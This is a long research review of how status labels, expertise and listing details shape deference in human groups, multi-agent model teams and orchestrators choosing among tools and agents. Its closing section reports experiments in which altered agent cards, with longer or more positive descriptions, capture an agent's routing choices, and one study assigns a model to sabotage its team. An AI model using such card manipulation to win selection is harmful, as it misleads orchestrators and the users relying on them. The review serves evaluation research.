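Nobody could be a real expert at the contrast task, so these experiments can't show whether groups overlook their best members. Studies of people who differ in skill are better suited to that question. Bunderson and Barton point out in *Status cues and expertise assessment in groups* that expertise is invisible, so colleagues have to infer it from things they can see. Groups often defer to people who only seem like experts.

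*Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups* (Bunderson, 2003) studied self-managed production teams at a large American technology company. Team members inferred one another's expertise partly from relevant attributes, such as experience and education, and partly from social categories, such as race and gender. They relied more on relevant attributes in teams that had worked together longer and shared decision-making, and more on social categories in newer teams with centralised control.

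The study also supports the theory's account of how status leads to influence. Bunderson found no evidence that these attributes affected influence except by changing how expert someone seemed, according to Washington University in St. Louis's *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004). A formal leadership role was a separate source of influence.

Teams performed better when influence went to the members with the relevant attributes. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way if successful teams have more time or inclination to learn who is good at what. Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, report that groups perform better when all members know who is expert at what. They also report that these groups discuss information more thoroughly and weigh it more appropriately.

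People can misjudge a colleague's competence even after watching them work. In *Investigating contributors to performance evaluations in small groups*, people solved a problem together and were then rated by one another and by qualified observers. Competence at the task explained less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings, even the observers'. Communication also affected the ratings, regardless of how competent the speaker was. Some competent members may not have shown their ability in the discussion, leaving the raters little evidence of it.

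Speaking time may depend on social categories such as gender. *If it doesn’t help, it doesn’t hurt?* measured influence by how long each team member contributed to the discussion. An average woman working on a mathematics problem contributed for about 181 seconds, while a man with the same ability and other measured characteristics contributed for about 28 seconds more. If listeners take talking as a sign of skill, as they often do according to the review *Making better decisions in groups*, this difference could make men seem more competent than equally able women.

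How much a relevant qualification helps someone also depends on how far the people judging them take it into account. For *By Whom and When Is Women's Expertise Recognized?*, Joshi (2014) collected the ratings that more than 500 scientists and engineers in over 60 teams gave one another. Women gave higher ratings to colleagues with more education, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Female Superstars Are Often Overlooked*.

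### When status is a reasonable guide

People who know nothing else about a stranger are arguably right to use status, because education and experience often go with ability. Barton and Bunderson (2014), in *Assessing member expertise in groups*, describe the mental shortcuts people use to judge expertise as "efficient but noisy", which allows that they can be worth using.

A calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and the higher-status person is right 60% of the time and the other 50%. When they disagree, the higher-status person is right in 60% of cases, so the group gains by deferring to that person. If the success rates are reversed, deferring to status gives the right answer in only 40% of disagreements. If they are equal, the group does no worse by deferring than by tossing a coin.

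The sergeants were in this last position. They had no good evidence about who was better at an ambiguous task, and deferring to a captain was no less accurate than keeping their own answers. Like a test in which a model chooses between identical tools, the experiment shows that a label influenced choices, but not that it made them worse. The effect still matters to the lower-status person, who loses influence for no good reason.

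The objection is much weaker when a group has better evidence. The bomber crews gave pilots more influence even on questions that the pilots got wrong. The burden of proof makes such errors likely, because it leads people to apply a status difference to new tasks without checking whether it predicts anything there. Status may be a good guide only to the tasks for which people acquired it.

However, the theory predicts that groups will undervalue a proven expert of low status but still defer to that person more than to a high-status colleague who is known to be bad at the task. Someone known to be good at the task has paths of only two and three links to success, which give an expectation value of about 0.75 by the same formulas. A low-status characteristic subtracts 0.18, leaving 0.57. If the colleague has the opposite combination, the expert's advantage shrinks by about a quarter but remains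 large.

Some evidence suggests that groups defer to their more capable members. *Subclinical Primary Psychopathy, but Not Physical Formidability or Attractiveness, Predicts Conversational Dominance* cites earlier research showing that more expert members have more influence when a problem has one demonstrably correct answer. Expertise is also a stronger predictor of who dominates the conversation in groups that do well. In one experiment, people saw dots on a screen for half a second, estimated how many there were, and could then change their answers. The screen showed everyone's answer and past performance, according to ZME Science. Participants were more likely to copy those who had done well, even against the majority, according to Lab Manager's *In Small Groups, People Follow High Performing Leaders*. However, the participants didn't talk to one another, so they had little besides past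 performance to influence them.

### Ways to weaken the effect of status

If people treat a status difference as relevant until something shows otherwise, evidence against its relevance should weaken its effect. A 1969 experiment by Freese supports this. Participants took a test of "meaning insight", the supposed ability to tell which of two non-English words means the same as a given English word. Some were then told that people who were good at this were also good at predicting social behaviour, and others were told that such people were bad at it. All then did the contrast task with a partner. Meaning-insight scores affected how often participants kept their answers only when they had been told that the two abilities went together. Hearing that people who were good at one skill were bad at another stopped participants from generalising to a third.

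Pointing out what two people have in common may also reduce the effect of status differences on deference. Seashore gave white women at a junior college a form that listed their partner's name, age, sex, race and school, and found that differences in race and school had no effect on how often they deferred. Cohen, Kiker and Kruse suspected that the similarities on the form were responsible. In their 1969 follow-up, some participants learned only that their partner was Black, or only that she attended Stanford, while others also learned that she was their age. Learning that they were the same age reduced the effect of the difference. The 1980 version of the theory does not predict this, because it does not assume that people will consider a similarity unrelated to the task. Still, the result suggests that irrelevant details can weaken a status effect as well as create one.

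Accurate feedback on performance is a more direct remedy. Coll, Bain and colleagues, in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, found that true feedback helped people identify the expert among them. But it caused trouble when the experimenters then put the group's worst performer in charge. Groups whose worst performer held power without this feedback did not have the same trouble. Telling people who is best is therefore of limited use if the group's rules prevent them from acting on it.

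Feedback also requires a task that reveals ability. *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving* proposes that groups can recognise expertise when a problem is difficult, has answers that members can show are correct, and draws on the same ability each time. Members should also have equal status, experience with the task, and information that shows who is good at it. Many committees and juries meet few of these conditions.

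Researchers have used the theory to design interventions for Black students in classrooms and for women in leadership positions. Webster and Walker (2016), in *The theories of status characteristics and expectation states*, caution that it identifies ways to intensify inequalities as well as to overcome them. Berger and colleagues had shown one way to intensify them in an experiment on pay. They told participants that people with high contrast sensitivity normally earned 25 cents a trial and people with low sensitivity earned 10 cents. They then said they had no time to test contrast sensitivity and would set pay by meaning-insight scores instead. Although this was plainly arbitrary, the scores affected how often participants deferred to their partners on the contrast task.

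## Whether language models respond to status labels

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and much of it describes managers, experts and trainees. The models may therefore defer to rank, as people tend to. Barkett tested this on pairs of models by adapting the sergeants' experiment. An orchestrator choosing an agent usually has no answer of its own to defend, so these results on deference apply to delegation only indirectly.

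### Two models rate a film review

In each trial, two models with no memory of earlier trials read the same film review and rated its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final rating. The instructions said that it was legitimate to consider a partner's judgement and that only the accuracy of the final rating mattered. Barkett counted a model as deferring if its rating moved towards its partner's first rating by more than 0.01.

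Some pairs consisted of two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Others combined GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. The initial instructions either called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", or gave both the same moderate status. One group of mixed pairs received no status information. Each row of the table covers about 500 trials. The last column is an estimate from the published confidence intervals.

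| Pair | Status | GPT-4.1-nano deferred | Its partner deferred | Only one of them deferred (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models | Partner is junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 36% |
| Identical models | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 2% |
| With GPT-3.5-turbo | Partner is junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40% |
| With GPT-3.5-turbo | Partner is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | 3% |
| With GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 3% |
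| With GPT-3.5-turbo | No information | 75.8% | 75.4% | 3% |

Between identical models, the labels produced a gap of 35 percentage points in how often each deferred, and the gap almost disappeared when both had equal status. The labels had much less effect when they favoured the weaker model. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred 41 points more often than GPT-4.1-nano when it was the junior, but only 3 points less often when it was the senior.

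### Capability or disagreement

Barkett concludes that capability affects deference more than status does. When both models had equal status, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to its stronger partner in 77.9% of trials, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred to a copy of itself in about 43%. Barkett proposes that models implicitly represent their relative ability, so the weaker one treats a disagreement as a sign that it is wrong.

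However, GPT-4.1-nano changed just as much. Its deference rose from 42.5% with a copy of itself to 75.7% with the weaker model, but it should have fallen if capability had caused the change. It is also unclear how either model could have identified a stronger partner, since the published prompts never name the partner's model and each model received only one number from its partner's work.

A simpler explanation is that identical models disagree less often and so have fewer chances to defer. The deference rate is a share of all trials, including those in which both models gave the same first rating. Two copies of a model with the same review and instructions will often give the same rating. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested models on predicting what others believe, found that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

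Barkett does not report how often the first ratings matched, but the confidence intervals provide a clue. For identical models of equal status, the gap between the two deference rates was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.0. If each model had deferred independently of the other, the interval would have been about 12 points wide. The narrow one implies that the models usually deferred in the same trials. The standard error of the gap is given by

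$$SE^2 = \frac{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}{n}$$

where *b* and *c* are the shares of trials in which only the second or only the first model deferred, and *n* is the number of trials. Solving for *b* + *c* gives about 2%, or 11 trials out of 497. Both models moved in about 42% of trials and neither moved in about 56%. In mixed pairs of equal status, both moved in about 75% and neither in about 22%.

One would expect this if the models moved their ratings closer together whenever they differed. The models may also have ignored some small differences, which would produce a similar pattern. Either behavior could explain the higher rates in mixed pairs, even if the models had not identified which of them was better.

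The same calculation casts doubt on whether the junior label made a model more deferential. At least one of the identical models changed its rating in about 44% of trials under equal status and in about 60% when one was senior. The models received their labels before making their first ratings, so the different instructions may have caused more initial disagreements. If these percentages approximate how often the models disagreed, the junior gave way in nearly every disagreement, as equal-status models did, while the senior gave way in only about 40%.

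The mixed pairs fit this account. Making GPT-4.1-nano the senior halved its deference, so the label seems mainly to have made that model keep its own answer. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred at much the same rate whatever its label, though that could be a quirk of one old model. This would explain why making GPT-3.5-turbo the senior had so little effect.

A better test would control the partner's ratings, as the sergeants' experiment did with a machine, and count only disagreements. It would also measure how much each model changes its rating. The existing rule counts a change from 0.70 to 0.72 the same as adopting the partner's rating in full, so if two models both move to the midpoint between their ratings, both count as deferring. The reviews were labeled positive or negative, but Barkett did not report whether revision made the ratings more accurate. The experiment also used only two small OpenAI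 models and one task, so it cannot show how current orchestrators behave.

### Credentials, instructions and job titles

In a pilot, Barkett described the models' credentials and expertise without ranking them. The gap in deference was 6 points and could have been due to chance (p = .23). The 35-point gap appeared only after the prompts assigned the models ranks and stated whose "judgment takes precedence". Barkett therefore suggests the models were following an instruction about how to weigh two opinions, rather than inferring ability from status as people do.

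The sergeants received no such instruction, but the gap among those who knew only their partner's rank was also 6 points and no more conclusive. Credentials may still have a small effect on models. An agent card that lists its provider's qualifications is closer to the pilot than to the full experiment, because the card normally has no authority over whose judgement the orchestrator puts first.

Job titles have some effect in conversation. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six models roles such as school principal and teacher and had one role try to persuade the other. Persuasion succeeded more often when the persuader had the higher status, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. The difference was 6.1 points for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, 1.6 for the larger and 2.5 for GPT-5. The openings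 came from existing dialogues, but the models wrote the rest. A model playing a principal may therefore have argued more forcefully, and the speaker's title may not have influenced the listener directly.

In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of agents' titles separately from that of their arguments. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. The researchers chose this question because it usually has no agreed answer. One agent was called "General Public" and the other had one of nine titles, such as Judge, Mentor or Expert. In one experiment, the researchers took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's title. They compared the first agent's opening choice with the second agent's choice after its first reply.

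When GPT-4o played two General Public agents, these choices matched in 91.3% of cases on one dataset. With the same conversation, they matched in 53.8% of cases when the second agent was called a Judge and 65.0% when it was called an Expert. Some of the drop may come from ties, which count as agreement only with another tie. GPT-4o gave both pieces the same score in 12% to 45% of cases when it had a title and could talk freely. With DeepSeek R1, agreement on the same dataset fell from 93.8% to between 80.0% and 87.5%. On the other dataset, it did not fall consistently.

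Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that agents with authority stick to their positions while ordinary agents are flexible. As in Barkett's experiment, a title mostly affected the agent that had it. In expectation states theory, by contrast, status also changes what others expect of its holder. An orchestrator reads other agents' titles, so a title's effect on its holder does not show that the orchestrator would choose a candidate with an impressive title.

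They also report that titles implying expertise or personal respect have more influence than formal positions, as some research on people has found. Their results support this for GPT-4o but not clearly for DeepSeek R1. When GPT-4o played both agents on the first dataset, the General Public agent's agreement with its partner's early choice rose between the first and fourth turns by an average of 1.6 points if the partner held a formal position and 7.9 points if the partner was an expert. With DeepSeek R1, it rose by 10.4 points in both cases.

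Models may defer to peers that have no title. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which models exchange answers before a final decision. They found that models were far more likely to adopt a peer's answer uncritically than to cling to their own. To counter this, they removed the markers showing which answer came from the model itself and which from a peer, so that the model has to weigh both by their content.

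### Whether teams of models use their best member

Moving towards a partner's answer helps when the partner has better information, but it can also weaken an expert's contribution. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four models that discussed each task for four rounds and then voted. In one task, taken from research on human groups, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One model received the information behind NASA's expert ranking. The others were either not told which model this was or explicitly told to rely on it.

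The teams' rankings were worse than the expert's own, and telling the other models which of them was the expert made no clear difference. On the Moon task, the teams' error exceeded the expert's by 79% when the others hadn't been told and by 82% when they had. On a similar task about a yacht fire, the figures were 56% and 59%. On a third task, choosing a student president, the excess fell from 99% to 74%, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a real improvement.

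Conversation records suggest that teams fell behind their expert because they compromised. Teams tended to do worse when other members proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and better when those members adopted the expert's view. Both correlations were clear on two of the three tasks. They don't prove that compromise caused the errors, but bigger teams also fell further behind their expert, as one would expect if every member's opinion diluted the expert's. Compromise also offers some protection, since teams lost little accuracy when one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the result.

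Results are less bleak on tests with a correct answer. Pappu and colleagues gave teams of models with different strengths 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The expert on each question was a model that could answer it correctly, if the team had one. The last column below shows the accuracy a team would have if it always found and followed the expert.

| Test | Team, expert not identified | Team, expert identified | Best single model | At least one model correct |
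|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. These figures compare the first column with the last, so they don't measure the loss from using a team instead of its best single model. Without help, the teams came within two points of that model on four tests and fell well behind only in mathematics. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance. The last column is also a demanding standard, because a model that guesses correctly counts as an expert on that question.

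Teams that knew which member was the expert on each question beat the best single model on four of the five tests, though the single model had no such help. Their gap to the ideal team shrank to between 4% and 24%. On three tests, knowing the expert improved the team's results by more than the shortfall that remained because the team didn't fully follow the expert. Pappu and colleagues argue that the main problem is using expertise rather than finding it, but their ranking tasks support that view better than these tests do.

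The paper contrasts the models with human groups, which earlier studies found could perform as well as their best member once they knew who that was. It did not test human teams on the same materials, so differences in instructions or in the number of rounds may explain part of the contrast. Still, the models' compromises differ from the human habit of deferring to irrelevant status, because the model teams gave too little influence to a member with relevant knowledge.

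An orchestrator could avoid the compromise by sending the whole question to the expert and using its answer. It would still have to know which model was the expert, and in the experiment the researchers supplied this information.

### Choosing between a human expert and an algorithm

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, studied delegation. They adapted two experiments on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a human's. In mid-2024 they tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families.

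In the first experiment, the models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. They had no information about how well either performed. All eight models gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points. Five favoured the human on every task, while people in the original study favoured the human on 77% of tasks. The models also tended to show the largest gaps on the same tasks as people.

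The models trusted the algorithm less when it was called an "LLM agent" and more when it was described as an expert algorithm, such as an "autonomous driving algorithm". In both cases, they still trusted the human significantly more than the algorithm.

The second experiment gave the models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, together with the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models then bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The human and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half the trials, so a model that always backed the better one would choose the human half the time. The models chose the algorithm in about 70% of bets on student performance and on reoffending. On heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of bets and the human in 35%, and made no choice in the rest.

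Bo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for the chance of backing the better predictor. For the 2024 models it is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = -0.78 + 2.04A + 1.52L + 0.58AL$$

where *A* is 1 if the better predictor is the algorithm and *L* is 1 for the larger model in each family. The table gives the resulting probabilities for a typical task. Its last column uses the coefficients from a repeat of the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

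| Model size | Better predictor | Backed it, 2024 models | Backed it, 2026 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Human | 31% | 93% |
| Smaller | Algorithm | 78% | 98% |
| Larger | Human | 68% | 96% |
| Larger | Algorithm | 97% | More than 99% |

When the human was the better predictor, the smaller models of 2024 did worse than chance. When the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference for either, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias, even though the models could see the relevant record. People showed the opposite bias, avoiding bets on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

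The 2024 models thus favoured humans when asked about trust but algorithms when placing bets. Only the betting experiment supplied a track record, so the reversal may not mean that the models' choices contradicted their stated opinions. Bo and colleagues kept close to the original human studies and did not match the two sets of prompts, so it is hard to tell whether the bet or the record reversed the preference. An experiment could separate these effects by asking for trust ratings with the record and for bets without it.

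The newer models nearly always backed the better predictor. They may still have favoured algorithms slightly, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). Their trust ratings shifted away from humans and towards algorithms. All six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict, although the average gap was close to zero for every model except GPT-5, where it favoured the algorithm. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable public attitudes to AI in the training text may both have contributed to the change. The resemblance to human distrust of algorithms had largely gone within about 18 months, so a label's effect on one generation of models is weak evidence of its effect on the next.

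## What shifts the choice between equivalent candidates

When two candidates can do a task equally well, the orchestrator's choice could depend on their names, descriptions, parameter schemas or positions in the list, as well as on labels such as "human" or "algorithm". Researchers have tested this on real services with the same function, and on copies of a single tool or agent that differ in one detail.

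### Real services with the same function

Blankenstein and colleagues took their ten groups of five services from RapidAPI. The groups covered jobs such as weather forecasting, translation and geocoding, which converts addresses to map coordinates and back. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five services could handle, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider. Each of the seven main models reasoned briefly about a request, then called at most one service.

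The table separates the two distances behind the average bias scores of 0.25 to 0.38.

| Model | Distance for services | Distance for positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
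| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

A model that always picked the first service would score 0.8 for position and 0 for services, because the rotation puts each service first equally often. A model that always picked the same service would score 0 for position and 0.8 for services. Both would average 0.4, so a score of 0.38 is close to what a model would get by following either rule.

The separate distances show that the DeepSeek model relied more on list position and the largest Qwen3 model more on the service itself. The choice also depended on the group of services. In geocoding, all the models concentrated on one service, and some services got ten times as many calls as others. Where no service stood out, the models relied more on list position.

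Five of the seven models tended to favour the same services. The exceptions were GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools. This agreement matters to providers because a service that loses work from one model is less likely to gain it from another.

Changing the set-up altered the bias but did not remove it. Blankenstein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's average bias score fell from 0.350 to 0.285 when they raised its temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 2. Larger Qwen3 models showed less bias than smaller ones. Rewording the standing instructions changed which services GPT-3.5-turbo preferred. Among sentiment-detection services, the bias depended more on which candidates were listed than on how many.

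### Looking for the cause

Blankenstein and colleagues tried to predict each service's share from seven features. Two measured how closely the service's descriptions matched the requests. The others were its age, the length of its text, its number of parameters, its readability and its count of promotional words.

The match between request and description was the best predictor of which service a model chose. For the description of the specific function, the correlation between this match and a service's share of selections was 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Promotional words, readability and the number of parameters had no consistent relationship with the choice.

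Even the best predictor was fairly weak. Only two of the 21 published correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Together, the seven features explained 14% to 39% of the variation in shares, depending on the model. With 50 services, seven meaningless features would explain about 14% on average, so the lowest figure may reflect no real relationship. A more flexible statistical method often predicted worse than guessing the average.

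Changing the text directly gave clearer results, although Blankenstein and colleagues did this only with Gemini and GPT-3.5-turbo. When they replaced the tool descriptions and parameter explanations with random text, about 45% of Gemini's choices moved to a different service. Scrambling only the description of the most popular service in each group moved 42% of choices, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved 34%. Random names had smaller and less predictable effects, and random parameter explanations had the smallest effect.

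Swapping the two descriptions reversed the services' popularity in one group but made little difference in another. Meaningless text did not make choices more even. Gemini's distance from equal shares rose to about 0.42, which suggests that something in the remaining information, perhaps the names of the input fields, still influenced its choices.

Familiarity may also affect the choice. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on roughly 3.5 million tokens of text about a single language-identification service. The model chose the service for 0.6% of requests before this training, 12.2% a third of the way through, and 12.8% at the end.

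This was a twentyfold increase, but the service's share was still below the 20% that an equal split would give it. The researchers report no comparison with a model trained on the same amount of unrelated text, so some of the increase may come from further training on any text. Few real services would make up so much of a model's training text. The experiment shows that exposure can create a preference, but not how much of the bias in ordinary models comes from exposure.

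### Changing one field at a time

Real services differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affects the choice. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) therefore built sets of tools that differed in a single field. They based the variants on records of 367,174 MCP tools, where tools with the same function often have different input fields. For example, 169 tools named "send_email" had 78 different sets of input fields.

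Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The five tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order and two jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub: reporting an issue and proposing a code change. Each task had 50 requests. A model chose among two, three or five tools that differed only in server name, tool name, description or parameter schema. (The server is the software that provides the tool, and its name appears joined to the tool's.)

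Each field had two versions. For names and schemas, one was more common in the records than the other. For descriptions, one briefly stated what the tool does, and the other also explained its inputs. The candidates were rotated through the positions. The experiment measured only which candidate was chosen, since no tool ran.

To separate the effect of a field from the effect of list order, Li and colleagues used the conditional logit model, a standard method in economics for analysing choices among a few options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveyed models of this kind. The probability of choosing candidate *i* is

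$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}}$$

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the candidate has the version being tested and 0 if it has the other one. The coefficient *β* is the effect of that version, and *γᵢ* is the effect of the candidate's position compared with last place.

Suppose three flight agents are identical except that one has a fuller description, with a coefficient of 1.48, and that their order has no effect. That agent has a weight of *e*^1.48, or about 4.4, and the others have a weight of 1 each. Its share of the work is 4.4 / (4.4 + 1 + 1), or about 69%, compared with 33% if all three had the same description.

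Position can outweigh this advantage. Suppose there are only two agents, and first place has a coefficient of 2. If the agent with the plain description is listed first, its weight is *e*², or about 7.4. The favoured agent has a weight of 4.4, so its share is only 4.4 / (4.4 + 7.4), or about 37%.

The next table summarises the results for three candidates. There are 30 combinations of model and task, because the requests for code changes came in two forms. An effect counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The third column gives the median size of the clear effects, and the last column converts that median into a share, as in the first example. The medians for descriptions and tool names are calculated from the published coefficients.

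| Field | Combinations with a clear effect | Median size | Share of one favoured tool among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 3.82 | 96% |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 1.72 | 74% |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 1.48 | 69% |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 0.84 | 54% |

Some totals are below 30 because the model's choices were too one-sided to give a finite estimate. In the two missing cases for parameter schemas, Gemini and Qwen chose the more common layout every time. The medians leave out unclear effects, so they overestimate a field's typical influence, especially for tool names.

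The parameter schema had the largest clear effect in 19 of the 30 combinations, nearly always favouring the more common version. All 21 clear effects of the description favoured the fuller version. The effects of server names were less consistent. GPT-5.4 mini more often chose the candidate with the less common server name for weather, and Gemini did so for issue reporting.

### When a fuller description helps

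The benefit of a fuller description depended on how many rivals also had one. In the email task, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini and DeepSeek clearly favoured the fuller description when only a minority of the tools had it. When most had it, the preference disappeared, and Gemini favoured the brief description. With three tools, Gemini's coefficient was 3.50 when one tool had the fuller description and −1.83 when two did, so the combined estimate of 0.55 describes neither case well.

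This also shows a limit of the conditional logit model, which assumes that a description has the same effect no matter how many rivals share it. The result suggests that providers gain less from improving a description once competitors have improved theirs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected ten groups of five real MCP servers, with every server in a group serving the same function. In each group, they rewrote only one server's description to correct errors, state clearly its purpose and when to use it, and add missing details. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests. It chose that server for 78% of the vaguest requests and 68% of the most detailed.

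In a separate test, Wang and colleagues varied one quality of the description at a time. A clear statement of purpose raised a server's share by 11.6 percentage points, accuracy by 8.8, completeness by 5.9 and conciseness by only 1.5. It is encouraging for users that clarity and accuracy had the largest effects. However, the 72% figure may overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the researchers compared it with an equal share of 20% rather than with the server's own share before the change.

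### Field names and layout

Parameter schemas strongly affect which tool a model chooses. Li and colleagues found that models use a schema to judge whether a tool suits the request, although its main purpose is to tell the model how to call a tool it has already chosen.

The clearest example comes from the email task, where two tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. When the field was "to" in the first tool and "recipient_id" in the second, the five models chose the second tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the second tool's field was renamed "receiver", they chose it in 35% to 51% of trials.

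The name "recipient_id" sounds like an identification number, while the requests gave email addresses. This mismatch is a likelier explanation for the models' choices than word matching alone, because "receiver" did not appear in the requests either. A further test supports this. When both tools had the same short explanation of each field, the models chose the tool with "to" in 50% to 60% of trials, down from 90% to 99%.

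Models also preferred tools with several separate fields to tools with a single combined one. One version of a tool for reporting issues had fields for the repository, its owner, and the issue's title and text. The other had one catch-all field with no indication of what to put in it. With three candidates, the models chose a tool with separate fields in at least 93% of trials. This is sensible, because a model that had to guess what to put in the catch-all field might well get it wrong.

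The wording of the request also affected the choice. Some requests to propose a code change named the repository and its owner separately, while others gave both as a single path. All five models preferred tools with separate fields for the two when the request named them separately. This preference weakened for every model when the request gave a path, and Qwen then favoured the tool with a single field.

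The models therefore seem to compare the inputs a tool requires with the information in the request. This is a reasonable test of a tool's suitability, even though the models failed to identify "recipient_id" as a usable field. Users lost nothing, since both tools could send the email. But a provider with that field name would lose almost all its work to a rival, and could recover about half of the lost work by renaming or explaining the field.

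### Why two studies disagree about parameters

Blankenstein and colleagues found that parameters mattered least, while Li and colleagues found that they mattered most, but the two groups changed different things. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explains each parameter but kept the field names and layout. A model can usually fill in a field called "city" without an explanation. Li and colleagues changed the field names and layout, and in their main comparisons the fields had no explanatory text.

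The clarity of the field names connects the two findings. An explanation made a large difference when the name was misleading, as with "recipient_id", but almost none when it was clear, as when one tool called the text of the email "body" and the other "message". The two groups also tested different generations of models, which may account for some of the disagreement.

Neither study can rank the fields in general, because a field's effect depends on how much the researchers change it. If Li and colleagues had tried only "receiver", they would have concluded that the name of the recipient field hardly matters. Their tool names also differed very little. In one task, they were "send_email" and "send_gmail". At the other extreme, replacing a description with random text is a bigger change than any provider would make.

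### When list order decides

Listing order has the most influence when little else distinguishes the candidates. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models tested by Li and colleagues chose the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano pairs of tools with identical listings. A tool's share of the work was about 72 percentage points higher when it came first, so the first tool got about 86% and the second about 14%.

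Models do not always favour the candidate listed first. In exploratory trials by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. But in Li and colleagues' order-placing task, the same model always chose the first tool unless the parameter schemas differed. The bias therefore seems to depend on the task and the instructions as well as the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also reports large order effects among AI shopping agents, and these effects differ between models. The agents also responded to price, ratings and reviews, so order can matter even when there are better reasons to choose one option over another.

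A strong enough preference for one tool can outweigh list order. In the same order-placing task, GPT-5.4 mini chose the tool with separate fields in 97% of trials, wherever it was in the list. Li and colleagues also tested two email tools that differed in all four fields at once. Position had less influence than the parameter schema in the four models for which they could estimate the effects precisely.

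Real listings usually differ in several fields, so tests with identical tools probably exaggerate the importance of order. Order can still have a considerable effect when listings differ. Blankenstein and colleagues used services with quite different listings, and order affected the choices of every model they tested.

Order causes misallocation when the better tool comes later in the list and its listing doesn't show that it is better.

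### Duplicate flight-booking agents

The experiments so far used tools and services, but Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) tested the cards of A2A agents in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. They duplicated the card of a flight-booking agent and changed the name or description on one copy. They then gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older models, a list of cards and 106 requests to book flights, and asked which agent to use.

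| Difference between the two cards | Version the models preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description repeated the same text three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive and the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| The descriptions were similar in tone | The more positive of the two | 84% |

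In the test of longer descriptions, neither model chose the flight agent with the shorter description, even though the longer one only repeated its text and added no information. All the choices that didn't go to the agent with the longer description went to a coordinating agent that was also on the list, often for vaguer requests such as help with a family trip.

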